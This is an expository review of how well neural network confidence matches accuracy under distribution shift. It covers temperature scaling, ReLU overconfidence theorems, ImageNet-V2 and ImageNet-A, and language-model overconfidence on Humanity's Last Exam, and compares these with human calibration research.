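A temperature fitted to noisy pictures gives the largest calibration error on the mildest distortions. Noisy pictures require a higher temperature, which can only lower confidence, so a network that was nearly calibrated at distortion strength 1 must have become underconfident there.

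So classifiers can be overconfident on hard pictures and underconfident on easy ones, but they have no fixed crossover like the one near 75% accuracy in the human data. The crossover depends on which pictures were used to fit the temperature. A classifier whose temperature was fitted on clear pictures has almost no calibration error on them, because the fitting removes it, and would be underconfident only on pictures that are easier still.

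Merkle's proof shows that the presence of the effect alone explains nothing. Its size is more informative here than in human studies, because chance hardly changes accuracy measured on tens of thousands of pictures.

PMM theory allows for a partial fall in confidence but does not predict its size. If fog hides some cues, a judge who knows the validity of the remaining ones becomes less accurate and less confident to the same degree. If a distortion creates false cues, as when random specks look like fur, accuracy falls but confidence does not. A mixture of the two effects would produce results like those measured. Testing this would require measuring how often particular cues still indicate the right answer in distorted pictures, but the benchmarks record only the network's final answers and probabilities.

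### New scanners, hospitals and habitats

Distortions made by software are easy to grade by strength, but findings about them do not always hold for natural shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with such shifts. Four were medical: classifying breast density in mammograms from new scanners, detecting disease in chest X-rays from a second collection, grading eye disease in photographs from other countries, and detecting tumours in tissue stained at other hospitals. The other four involved recognising wild animals in new places, new subtypes of familiar classes, or drawings and paintings after training on photographs. Class frequencies also changed in four of the eight tasks.

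Models that started from a large pretrained network, such as CLIP, were much better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted pictures and with every calibration method. A comparison of models of different sizes indicated that the improvement came from pretraining rather than size. On the item-selection account, this may be because pretraining widens the reference class, so the new pictures are less exceptional in it. The experiment did not test this explanation, and pretraining also improved accuracy.

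Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models, whichever calibration method was used. Calibrating each model before averaging their predictions worked better on shifted pictures, but calibrating the average worked better on familiar pictures in most tasks. Ensembles of pretrained models gave the best results overall.

More surprisingly, the researchers improved single models' calibration under shift by adding photographs of textures to the calibration pictures, about one for every ten, and labelling each texture as equally likely to belong to every class. Calibration improved on all eight tasks, including the medical ones, although the textures had nothing to do with any of them. After accounting for the use of textures, the researchers found that more elaborate calibrators did no better than temperature scaling.

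The likely reason is that any confident answer about a texture counts as an error, so the temperature that best fits the mixed set is higher. A higher temperature reduces overconfidence on shifted pictures of any kind, but it also makes the model underconfident on familiar ones, as T = 7.4 did in the fog example. On five of the eight tasks, methods that did better on shifted pictures tended to do worse on familiar ones, sometimes by a wide margin, which fits this explanation. In ensembles, where averaging has already lowered confidence, adding textures often made calibration worse on both kinds of picture.

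Training can also lower a model's confidence. Roschewitz and colleagues trained some models with labels that gave the correct class a probability of a little over 95% instead of 100%, and with a reward for spreading probability across the classes. This combination halved the ECE under shift on two of the tasks when they used no calibrator, but it brought no consistent further benefit when they used one.

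### Repairs that respond to difficulty

A fixed reduction in confidence is too large for easy pictures and too small for hard ones. Two methods instead adjust the reduction for each new set of pictures, using the network's mean confidence as a sign of how hard the set is. Neither method needs labels for the new pictures.

Zou and colleagues made a hard calibration set without adding any new kind of picture. From 25,000 familiar pictures, they kept all those that the network had misclassified and only one correctly classified picture for every ten mistakes. They fitted one correction to the full set and another to the hard set, and blended the two:

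blended correction = a × familiar correction + (1 − a) × hard correction

a = mean confidence on the new pictures / mean confidence on the familiar pictures

For the sketches, a is 0.64, so the hard correction has a weight of 36%. Blending lowered the ECE of the temperature-scaled network on the sketches from 15.8% to 10.4%. On paintings and other artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, it lowered the ECE from 10.5% to 6.7%. On the distorted pictures, the ECE with blending stayed between 3.0% and 4.3% at all five strengths. Blending did slightly worse than ordinary temperature scaling at strengths 1 and 2, and better at strengths 3 to 5.

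The hard set is an extreme selected sample, mostly familiar questions that the network got wrong. A calibrator fitted to it also worked on sketches, which shows that a calibrator need not be fitted to sketches to work on them. This result is weak evidence that item selection caused the overconfidence, because the hard set only raises the temperature, and unrelated textures can do that too.

The weight a is better evidence about the cause. It helps because confidence has fallen, but not far enough, so amplifying the drop brings confidence closer to accuracy. The same correction would work for a judge who responds too weakly to difficulty.

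The method can do little when the network's confidence doesn't reflect its errors. One test set consisted of photographs that researchers chose because another classifier got them wrong. The network's mean confidence on these photographs was 68% of its level on familiar pictures, close to the 71% for the artistic renditions, but its ECE after blending was 38.1%, compared with 6.7% for the renditions.

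Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, pixelated the calibration pictures at five strengths and fitted a separate temperature to each of the five sets and to the clear pictures. For any new set of pictures, they used the temperature from the calibration set whose mean confidence was closest to the new set's. A hundred new pictures were enough to estimate that set's mean confidence.

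Pixelated pictures were good stand-ins for pictures with other distortions, and even for sketches, on which ECE fell from 16.1% to 10.7%. Matching on confidence was essential. When the researchers instead fitted a single temperature to all six sets together, ECE on the sketches was 15.9%, and calibration under mild distortion was worse than with ordinary temperature scaling.

The method did not help on Office-Home, which shows 65 kinds of everyday object as artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Its average ECE across the 12 changes of style was 14.3%, compared with 13.9% for ordinary temperature scaling. The two methods had identical ECEs in four cases, so the adaptive method must have chosen the temperature from the undistorted pictures in those cases.

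In one of these cases, the change from artworks to clip art, the ECE was 28.1%. The network's mean confidence must have stayed close to its level on familiar pictures, although the network was making many more mistakes than that confidence implied. Salvador and colleagues had also trained these networks on unlabelled pictures in the new style, using a technique that makes the network represent the two styles similarly. This may have prevented the fall in confidence that their correction relies on.

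### Pictures with nothing to recognise

In the theory of probabilistic mental models (PMM), a person who has no usable cue reports confidence at chance level. A classifier that followed this rule and had ten equally common classes would report 10% confidence in each class for a picture that shows none of them.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured the mean confidence of four classifiers on unfamiliar pictures. They made the noise pictures in the table by shuffling the pixels of training pictures or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result.

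| Trained on | Familiar pictures | Pictures from other collections | Noise | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 49–82% | 46% | 10% |
| House numbers | 98% | 72–73% | 72% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 74–80% | 83% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75% | 53–59% | 61% | 1% |

Confidence fell in every case but stayed well above chance. The digit classifier was 82% confident about handwritten letters, 65% about clothing and 49% about photographs. A defender of PMM theory could say that many of these pictures contain usable cues, such as the zero-like shape of a letter O. That explanation does not work for noise, and the CIFAR-10 classifier was more confident about noise than about photographs of classrooms.

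Training can lower a network's confidence to chance on one kind of unfamiliar image, but the effect may not extend far to other kinds. When Hein and colleagues also trained the classifiers to give all classes equal probability on noise, their confidence on noise fell to chance and their accuracy hardly changed. But the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100 stayed at 76%.

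The same paper contains a theorem about why networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, can be so confident on strange inputs. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Multiplying all of a picture's pixel values by an ever larger number s eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, every logit changes linearly with s, and the class whose logit has the greatest slope leads the others by a margin that grows without limit.

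If there are only two classes and that class leads by 0.1 × s, confidence is 73% at s = 10 and 99.3% at s = 50. A temperature of 2 only raises the s at which confidence reaches 99.3%, from 50 to 100. The theorem holds for almost every starting picture unless two classes have identical slopes in the final region, which is very unlikely in a trained network.

The theorem also requires inputs of unlimited size, so Hein and colleagues note that it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. They still tried the procedure on noise pictures, multiplying the pixel values until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the digit classifier and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 classifier. After they moved the pixel values back into the valid range, each of the four classifiers still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the pictures. Many valid pictures that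 show nothing therefore produce near-certainty, although cameras would rarely produce such pictures.

Whether confidence falls far from the training data depends on the network's design. Hein and colleagues proved that it does fall in radial basis function networks, which add up contributions from the training examples. Each contribution shrinks as exp(−γd²), where d is the distance from the new picture to the example and γ sets how fast it shrinks. Far from every example, all the logits are close to zero, so confidence is close to 1/K for K classes. These networks follow the PMM rule by design.

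### Drift towards a constant answer

Ordinary networks sometimes behave more like this than the theorem suggests. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied convolutional networks and transformers on eight data sets, with three different training objectives. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs came to a constant.

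The constant was close to the best prediction to make without seeing the picture. For a classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each class in training. With ten equally common classes, it is 10% for each, as in the PMM rule. If 90% of the training scans were healthy, the constant would be 90% confidence in "healthy", which is calibrated only if 90% of the new scans are healthy too.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers of the network. An unfamiliar picture produces activity that matches the learned weights poorly, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the bias terms, constants that the network adds at each layer whatever the input. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the bias terms alone produced outputs close to the class frequencies.

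The Amazon reviews data set is weaker evidence than the rest because the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident in their mistakes, so this selection would bring the outputs closer to the constant even if unfamiliarity had no effect.

The drift and the theorem can both hold for the same network. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying every pixel value by a positive number s multiplies every logit by s:

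f(s × x) = s × f(x)

Suppose a two-class classifier gives a familiar picture a lead of 4, or 98% confidence. An unfamiliar picture with pixel values of similar size matches the weights poorly and gets a lead of only 0.5, or 62% confidence, which illustrates the drift. Multiplying the unfamiliar picture's pixel values by ten raises its lead to 5 and confidence to 99%, as in the theorem.

Hein and colleagues keep the pattern of the input fixed and let its size grow without limit, while the mathematical analysis by Kang and colleagues keeps the size limited and changes the pattern. Ordinary photographs have limited pixel values, so the drift is the better guide to whether confidence rises or falls on them, though a poor guide to how much. The confidence of the CIFAR-10 classifier in the table fell from 95% to between 74% and 83%, when a complete drift would have taken it to 10%.

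*Exactness at Inference* (2026) also treats both results as correct under their own conditions. It adds that normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal activity within bounds, work against ever-growing outputs. Kang and colleagues found similar trends with and without such layers, so the drift does not depend on them. The 2026 paper cites the limit on softmax outputs as another reason, but that limit does not prevent overconfidence, because a softmax output can still approach 100%.

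Some unfamiliar pictures move a network's outputs away from the constant instead of towards it. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to mislead a classifier, these digits produced stronger activity in the network than ordinary ones, and outputs farther from the constant. In a network that estimated people's ages from their faces, blurring the faces moved the estimates towards the constant, but adding specks of noise moved them away from it, towards higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

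PMM theory needs to distinguish between removing a cue and creating a false one. Blurring removes a cue, so the network falls back on what it would predict without one, while specks create a false cue that the network treats as real. The theory explains the direction of both results, but only after the fact, because nobody had established beforehand that the network used texture to judge age.

Because the constant depends on the training objective, designers can choose an objective that makes it cautious. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any given class is −3.5, so a network that drifts towards its constant will abstain. As the pictures became less familiar, these networks abstained more often and their lead in reward over ordinary classifiers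 grew. The ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, even when they had the option.

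## Two rebuilt ImageNet test sets: one matched, one picked for failures

Fog and pixelation make pictures harder to classify, but nobody chose those pictures because a classifier would get them wrong. A closer test of the item-selection account needs two sets of ordinary photographs, one that resembles the original test set and one made up of photographs that classifiers get wrong. These would correspond to the representative and selected samples in the review by Juslin and his co-authors. Two groups built such sets for ImageNet in 2019.

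### A copy of the original test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) asked whether years of competition on the same test pictures had made classifiers look better than they were. They built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, by repeating the steps that had produced the original. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from a similar period, showed them to paid online workers in grids of 48, and asked the workers to select every picture of a given class, such as goldfish. At least ten workers saw each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it, and it measures how clearly the picture belongs to its class.

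Each grid also contained pictures from the original test, which had an average selection frequency of 71%. For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers drew ten new pictures with a similar spread of selection frequencies. They also made two other test sets from pictures that workers had selected more often.

| Version of ImageNet-V2 | Mean selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
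| Matched to the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Only pictures with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Pictures with the highest frequencies | 93% | +2.1 points |

All the classifiers did much worse on the matched version than on the original, although they should have done about equally well on both. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance cannot explain a drop this large, because with 10,000 pictures it moves accuracy by only about one point. If researchers had tuned their classifiers to the old test pictures, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the others. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder, probably because of small differences in how the workers had judged them.

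### How matching let in harder pictures

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select a picture, and matching on that estimate introduces bias.

Suppose half of the Flickr candidates have a true selection frequency of 60% and the other half 80%. The chance that exactly eight of ten workers select a picture is 12% if its true frequency is 60%, and 30% if it is 80%. Of the candidates that eight workers selected, 29% therefore have a true frequency of 60%, and the average is 74%. The original test pictures had already passed a similar filter, so fewer of them would be unclear. If one in ten had a true frequency of 60% and the rest 80%, those that eight workers selected would average 79%. Matching the two sets on eight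 selections out of ten would therefore yield Flickr pictures that are less clear than the original ones. This is regression to the mean, which also complicated the matched comparison in the human review.

Engstrom and colleagues use a simplified model to show that the matched set is a mixture of pictures with the intended selection frequencies and pictures that resemble the unfiltered candidates. With n workers per picture, the first group makes up a share n / (n + k) of the set, where k depends on how widely the true frequencies vary. If k is 4, the second group makes up 29% of the set with ten workers per picture and 9% with forty.

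Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers rate each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, so the copy was less clear than the original, not slightly clearer as the 2019 ratings had suggested. Both averages were higher than in 2019, perhaps because the new workers had passed a screening. To rule out an effect of the new procedure, Engstrom and colleagues also reanalysed the 2019 ratings. When they repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the accuracy loss grew from 12 to 14 points, as the explanation predicts.

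Finally, they estimated how accurate classifiers would be on ImageNet-V2 if its true selection frequencies matched the original's. Reweighting the pictures by the new ratings reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, though 40 ratings are still noisy. A standard correction for that noise reduced it to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5. By all three estimates, unclear pictures account for at least half of the drop.

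This result mostly supports the 2019 explanation, since Recht and colleagues had already found that accuracy depends heavily on selection frequency. But it weakens another of their findings, that newer classifiers lose less accuracy than older ones, because the difference is no longer measurable after the correction.

### Photographs that a network got wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from photographs that neural networks misclassified. They collected photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, a search engine and iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife pictures. Two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, classified ten crops of each photograph. The researchers discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. Graduate students then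 picked clear photographs from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the network filter, and the students kept 80. The finished set has 7,500 photographs.

The students could classify about 90% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% right on the original test pictures of the same 200 classes, but a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained from scratch scored only 2.2% on ImageNet-A. If the first two networks had failed through bad luck, this new one would have done much better, so the difficulty lies in the photographs and in what such networks learn.

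Other models also did poorly, though not as badly. A 152-layer ResNet scored 6.1%, and a ResNet-50 first trained on about ten times as many pictures scored 11.4%. The best model tested was DeiT-base, a vision transformer (a design borrowed from language models), which scored 28.2%.

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidates and described mistakes that fit PMM theory well. Classifiers associated feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and wood with nails. Each is a useful cue in most photographs, but the filter kept photographs in which such cues mislead. The researchers did not measure how often each cue is right in the training pictures, so nobody can use their examples to calculate how overconfident a network should be.

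### Where the comparison with quizzes is loose

The pairs of German cities were drawn at random from a defined reference class, but ImageNet-V2 was built to match an existing test set. The makers of that test set had already removed unclear pictures, so ImageNet-V2 does not represent photographs in general. This matters less for a network trained on ImageNet than for a person, because the network's training pictures came from the same source and passed a similar filter. The noisy matching is a more serious flaw because it made the "representative" set harder than its reference class.

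Besides being filtered, ImageNet-A has different sources and fewer classes than ordinary ImageNet, so some of the failures may come from unfamiliar scenes that would have been hard without any filter. The filter also targeted one kind of network. The set therefore focuses on the particular mistakes of a ResNet-50, while for a very different network it is closer to a set of generally hard pictures.

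The 15% rule probably affects confidence as well. It removes a photograph if the network hesitates, giving 45% to the wrong class and 40% to the right one, but keeps it if the network is confident, giving 85% to the wrong class and 5% to the right one. Quiz writers, by contrast, usually look only at whether people get a question wrong.

Selecting for confidence itself has a much stronger effect. Hendrycks and colleagues also made ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 pictures of things outside the 1,000 classes, keeping only those that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that ResNets and ensembles were more confident on these pictures than on ordinary ones. The result is weak evidence of how networks usually treat unfamiliar objects, because the filter removed the pictures that the ResNet-50 had classified with low confidence.

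### Does confidence stay the same?

In the simplest version of the item-selection account, a judge's confidence on a selected set stays at its usual level while accuracy falls. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, provide the figures needed to check this. They tried using a classifier's mean confidence to estimate its accuracy on new, unlabelled pictures. The error of that estimate is the size of the overconfidence score. The table gives averages over 12 networks and related models. The last column is calculated assuming that confidence matched accuracy on ordinary pictures.

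| Test pictures | Fall in accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Implied fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted by software | 33 points | 7.6 points | about 25 points |
| Natural shifts, including ImageNet-V2 | 23 points | 9.2 points | about 14 points |
| ImageNet-A | 87 points | 47.6 points | about 39 points |

Confidence fell substantially even on ImageNet-A, although the networks were still overconfident by almost 48 points. For every 10 points of accuracy they lost, their confidence dropped by about 4.5 points on ImageNet-A, 6 on the natural shifts and 8 on the distorted pictures. Part of the drop on ImageNet-A may come from the measure of confidence, which is the highest probability among the set's 200 classes and leaves out any probability a network assigns to the other 800.

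The natural shifts include sketches and artistic renditions, which are much harder than ImageNet-V2, the matched set. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports ImageNet-V2 separately. Three older networks had an ECE 1.6 to 5.1 points higher on it than on the original test. If their accuracy fell by about 12 points, as it did in 2019, their confidence must have fallen by roughly 7 to 10 points, most of the drop in accuracy.

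The fall in mean confidence on ImageNet-A is not evidence against selection, because selection can lower confidence by itself. Suppose a network is 100% confident on 80% of ordinary pictures and gets them all right. It is 50% confident on the rest and gets half of them right. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 90%, and it is perfectly calibrated. If someone keeps only the pictures it gets wrong, its accuracy falls to zero and its mean confidence falls to 50%, because it was 50% confident on each of them. That 40-point fall in confidence is almost exactly the fall in the table.

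For any perfectly calibrated judge with mean confidence m, whose confidence has variance v across questions,

mean confidence on the mistakes = m − v / (1 − m)

The network in the example has m = 0.9 and v = 0.04, which gives 0.5. Confidence stays constant under selection only if v is zero, meaning the judge is equally confident about every question. In PMM theory, some cues are weaker than others, and a person who collects failures will mostly collect questions that weak cues decide. The selection changes how often each cue is used as well as how often it is right. The agreement with the measured fall may be a coincidence, since Guillory and colleagues do not report how much the networks' confidence varied. Still, a partial fall in confidence is not enough to distinguish selection from weak sensitivity to difficulty.

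### Are equally hard sets equally overconfident?

Juslin and his co-authors tested the two explanations against each other in people by comparing selected and representative samples of equal difficulty. ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A cannot provide the same comparison for a single network, because its accuracy drops about 12 points on ImageNet-V2 and nearly 90 on ImageNet-A.

Guillory and colleagues come close to such a test by matching on confidence instead of accuracy. They fitted a line to predict the loss of accuracy from the fall in mean confidence. If confidence reflected difficulty in the same way on every set, one line would work for all. A line fitted to software distortions predicted accuracy on the natural shifts to within 5 points on average. On ImageNet-A, the same line was wrong by 38.9 points, and a line fitted to the natural shifts was wrong by 29.3. The networks made far more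 mistakes on these selected photographs than their fall in confidence would normally indicate. Zou and colleagues' correction, which was based on mean confidence, also failed on photographs that another classifier had misclassified.

This favours selection, but few ordinary shifts are as hard as ImageNet-A. The line therefore extends well beyond most of the data it was fitted to, and the true relation may curve.

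Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, offer evidence on the other side. They measured the accuracy and ECE of 180 models from 16 families, with test sets that included ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. Calibration was worse on sets that a network found harder, and families that were both accurate and well calibrated on ordinary pictures generally kept that advantage on both new sets. For some families, a simple curve described the relation across test sets:

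ECE = a × (error rate)^k

where a and k are constants for the family. On such a curve, two sets with the same error rate have the same ECE, however someone chose the pictures. If selection added much overconfidence of its own, ImageNet-A should lie clearly above the curve.

Both results may be right, because they concern different networks. Guillory and colleagues mostly tested ResNets and similar convolutional networks, which share many weaknesses with the ResNet-50 used to select the photographs. Minderer and colleagues included vision transformers and networks trained on hundreds of millions of other pictures. ImageNet-A is less of a selected sample for these networks. The item-selection account would predict this pattern, although neither study was designed to test that account.

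The curve also allows only a rough comparison. Minderer and colleagues report a good fit only for some model families and do not say how far ImageNet-A lies from each curve. They sorted the answers into 100 bins of equal size, which leaves only 75 photographs per bin for ImageNet-A. A perfectly calibrated network that was right half the time in every bin would still show an ECE of almost 5% by chance, compared with about 2% on the 40,000 ordinary pictures they used. A real effect of selection could be hard to distinguish from differences of this size, although an effect of 30 points would be clearly visible.

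Their measurements are public and cover 75 distorted versions of ImageNet, so for each network, researchers could pick a distorted set on which it is as accurate as it is on ImageNet-A and compare its overconfidence on the two sets. This would directly parallel the matched comparison for people.

### Newer networks

Researchers still use both sets to test calibration, for example in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026). Older networks tended to be overconfident, but Hekler and colleagues found that three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with an ECE of 9.4%. On ImageNet-V2, the three networks' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points because their accuracy dropped closer to their low confidence.

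On ImageNet-A, the newer networks' ECE stayed roughly stable, while older networks' ECE rose sharply. ConvNeXt was still underconfident, and its ECE was slightly lower than on ordinary pictures. Its confidence must therefore have fallen almost as much as its accuracy, which would not happen if its confidence were constant or only weakly sensitive to difficulty.

However, this good result depends on leaving the network's confidence uncorrected. Temperature scaling on ordinary pictures raised ConvNeXt's confidence and reduced its ECE on those pictures from 9.4% to 1.6%. With the same temperature, its ECE on ImageNet-A was higher than without any correction. Minderer and colleagues described this problem in 2021 for another underconfident family of networks. Such networks are "simply biased towards a high level of distribution shift", and look well calibrated when the test happens to be hard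 enough.

They suspected label smoothing, which Roschewitz and colleagues also tried and which trains networks with labels slightly below 100%. In their own experiments, label smoothing lowered confidence everywhere, and the amount that gave the lowest ECE varied with the strength of distortion. After temperature scaling, networks trained without label smoothing were the best calibrated at every strength.

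Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause in the newer networks, but one of their experiments suggests that training data is responsible. They retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT to recognise skin lesions and then distorted the test pictures. ECE rose with the error rate, as it does in older networks. They concluded that the stability on ImageNet came from training on very many similar pictures rather than from the networks' design. Minderer and colleagues had found that pretraining on 300 million pictures instead of 1.3 million left one network's ECE unchanged at 1.85% after temperature scaling, but they tested this only on ordinary pictures. If Hekler and colleagues are right, photographs that were unusual for a ResNet-50 may be fairly ordinary for a network trained on many more like them.

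## Humanity's Last Exam and 100 open conjectures: questions selected in two ways

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is roughly to language models what ImageNet-A is to image classifiers, since it consists of questions that existing models got wrong. Most models have been extremely overconfident on it. In 2026, a group of mathematicians and computer scientists selected questions in the opposite way, by asking a model to list unsolved conjectures that it expected to solve. The model was extremely overconfident about those too. A perfectly calibrated judge could have produced something like the first result but not the second.

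### Building the exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI wanted a test that would still be hard for models that scored above 90% on older ones. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how they collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, and offered $500,000 in prizes. The public version has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

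Contributors had to try each question on several models before submitting it. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. An exact-answer question passed only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by altering the number of options.

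Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Expert reviewers and the organisers chose the final set from these.

### Scores at release and since

Phan and colleagues asked each model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. They report the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which differs from ECE in squaring the gap in each bin:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (n(b) / N) × (acc(b) − conf(b))² )

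Squaring gives large gaps more weight. The judge whose 100 answers illustrated the ECE at the start has an RMS error of 40%, compared with an ECE of 34%. The grading instructions set missing confidence scores to 100%, which may have raised the error of some models.

The table separates the models used in the screening from the others. The results for the three later models come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version that the two organisations and their contributors published in *Nature*.

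| Model | Role | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Screening | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Screening | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Screening | 4.6% | 88% |
| o1 | Screening | 8.0% | 83% |
| Grok 2 | Not in screening | 3.0% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Not in screening | 6.6% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | Not in screening | 8.5% | 73% |
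| o3-mini (text questions only) | Not in screening | 13.4% | 80% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Released after HLE | 7.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Released after HLE | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Released after HLE | 25.3% | 50% |

The models used to screen the questions scored above zero on a second attempt partly because their answers vary between attempts. But their scores were still so low that most of the original failures cannot have been bad luck.

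Scores have risen a great deal since. In late November 2026, the top model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. The second-place model had 46.5% and 20%, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 had an accuracy of 46.1%. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists scores from May 2026 that are still among the highest: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 46.4% and a calibration error of 51%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had 44.3% and 38%.

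Calibration error tends to fall as accuracy rises, even if a model's confidence is no better informed, because there is less room for overconfidence. If the top model had given 100% confidence to every answer, its error would have been about 45%, so its actual 39% is only a modest improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 51% is close to the 54% it would have had with 100% confidence throughout. The runner-up's 20% is far below its corresponding figure.

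A model can also get a low calibration error by stating lower confidence on every question. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at mean confidence on HLE and on GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems that these models almost always solve. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Model | HLE accuracy | HLE confidence | GSM8k accuracy | GSM8k confidence | Confidence lost per 10 points of accuracy |
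|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 96.4% | 100% | 0.8 points |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.5 points |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 96.9% | 99% | 2.8 points |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 96.7% | 84% | 3.8 points |

In the review by Juslin and his co-authors, the human figures were 4.7 points on representative samples and 2.8 on selected ones. o3 was therefore not far from people, while o1 and o3-mini hardly responded to the change of test. o3 also showed a full hard-easy pattern, as it was overconfident by 35 points on HLE and underconfident by 13 on GSM8k.

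But o3's confidence gave little indication of which of its HLE answers were correct. Its calibration error was 34%, and Han and colleagues calculated that random confidence numbers would have given 36%, which is not significantly worse. They saw no clear relation between o3's confidence and its accuracy across the bins.

### What screening does to a perfect judge

Suppose a judge gives 900 answers with 95% confidence and 100 answers with 50% confidence, and is perfectly calibrated. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 90.5%. The judge gets 45 of the first group wrong and 50 of the second, which makes 95 mistakes. Someone then builds a test from those 95 questions:

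mean confidence = (45 × 95% + 50 × 50%) / 95 ≈ 71%

accuracy = 0%

The judge is now overconfident by 71 points. Its RMS calibration error is 75%, about the same as Claude 4 Sonnet's on HLE, although all its confidence ratings were appropriate for the original thousand questions.

Phan and colleagues argue that models with such low accuracy should recognise their uncertainty instead of giving wrong answers confidently. That is fair if something in the questions reveals their difficulty. It is too strict if the questions differ from others only in that models failed them, because the prompt does not mention this screening. A model told that the test contained only questions it had failed should report 0% confidence on every one.

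The screening figures give a rough idea of how much overconfidence this effect can explain. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts (19%) produced a question that passed. Each screening model was therefore right on at most 81% of the attempts, or about 86% if it was also the one model allowed to answer correctly on every multiple-choice question that passed. A perfectly calibrated model's average confidence on its mistakes is never higher than its average confidence on all its answers. If o1 had been perfectly calibrated on the attempted questions, its mean confidence on the ones it failed would have been at most 86%, and lower if its confidence varied, compared with 93% on HLE.

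So o1 was probably overconfident even before any questions were selected. The estimate is rough because some attempts may have been revised versions of the same question, and reviewers may have preferred clear questions that models answered with high confidence. The estimate also shows that screening could in principle account for most of a screening model's overconfidence on HLE.

### Models outside the screening

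The effect on a model that took no part in the screening depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the models that did. Suppose an old model and a new one both answer the same 100 questions with 90% confidence, and each gets 10 wrong. A test consists of the 10 that the old model failed.

| Mistakes the two models share | New model's accuracy on the test | New model's overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
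| All 10 | 0% | 90 points |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 40 points |
| 1 of 10, as expected by chance | 90% | 0 points |

When HLE was released, models that hadn't been used to screen its questions did almost as badly as those that had. Grok 2's accuracy was lower than o1's, and its calibration error was higher. If the screening had selected for failures peculiar to a few models, the others would have scored much better. Language models learn from much of the same text, so a misleading association in that text could easily cause errors in several of them.

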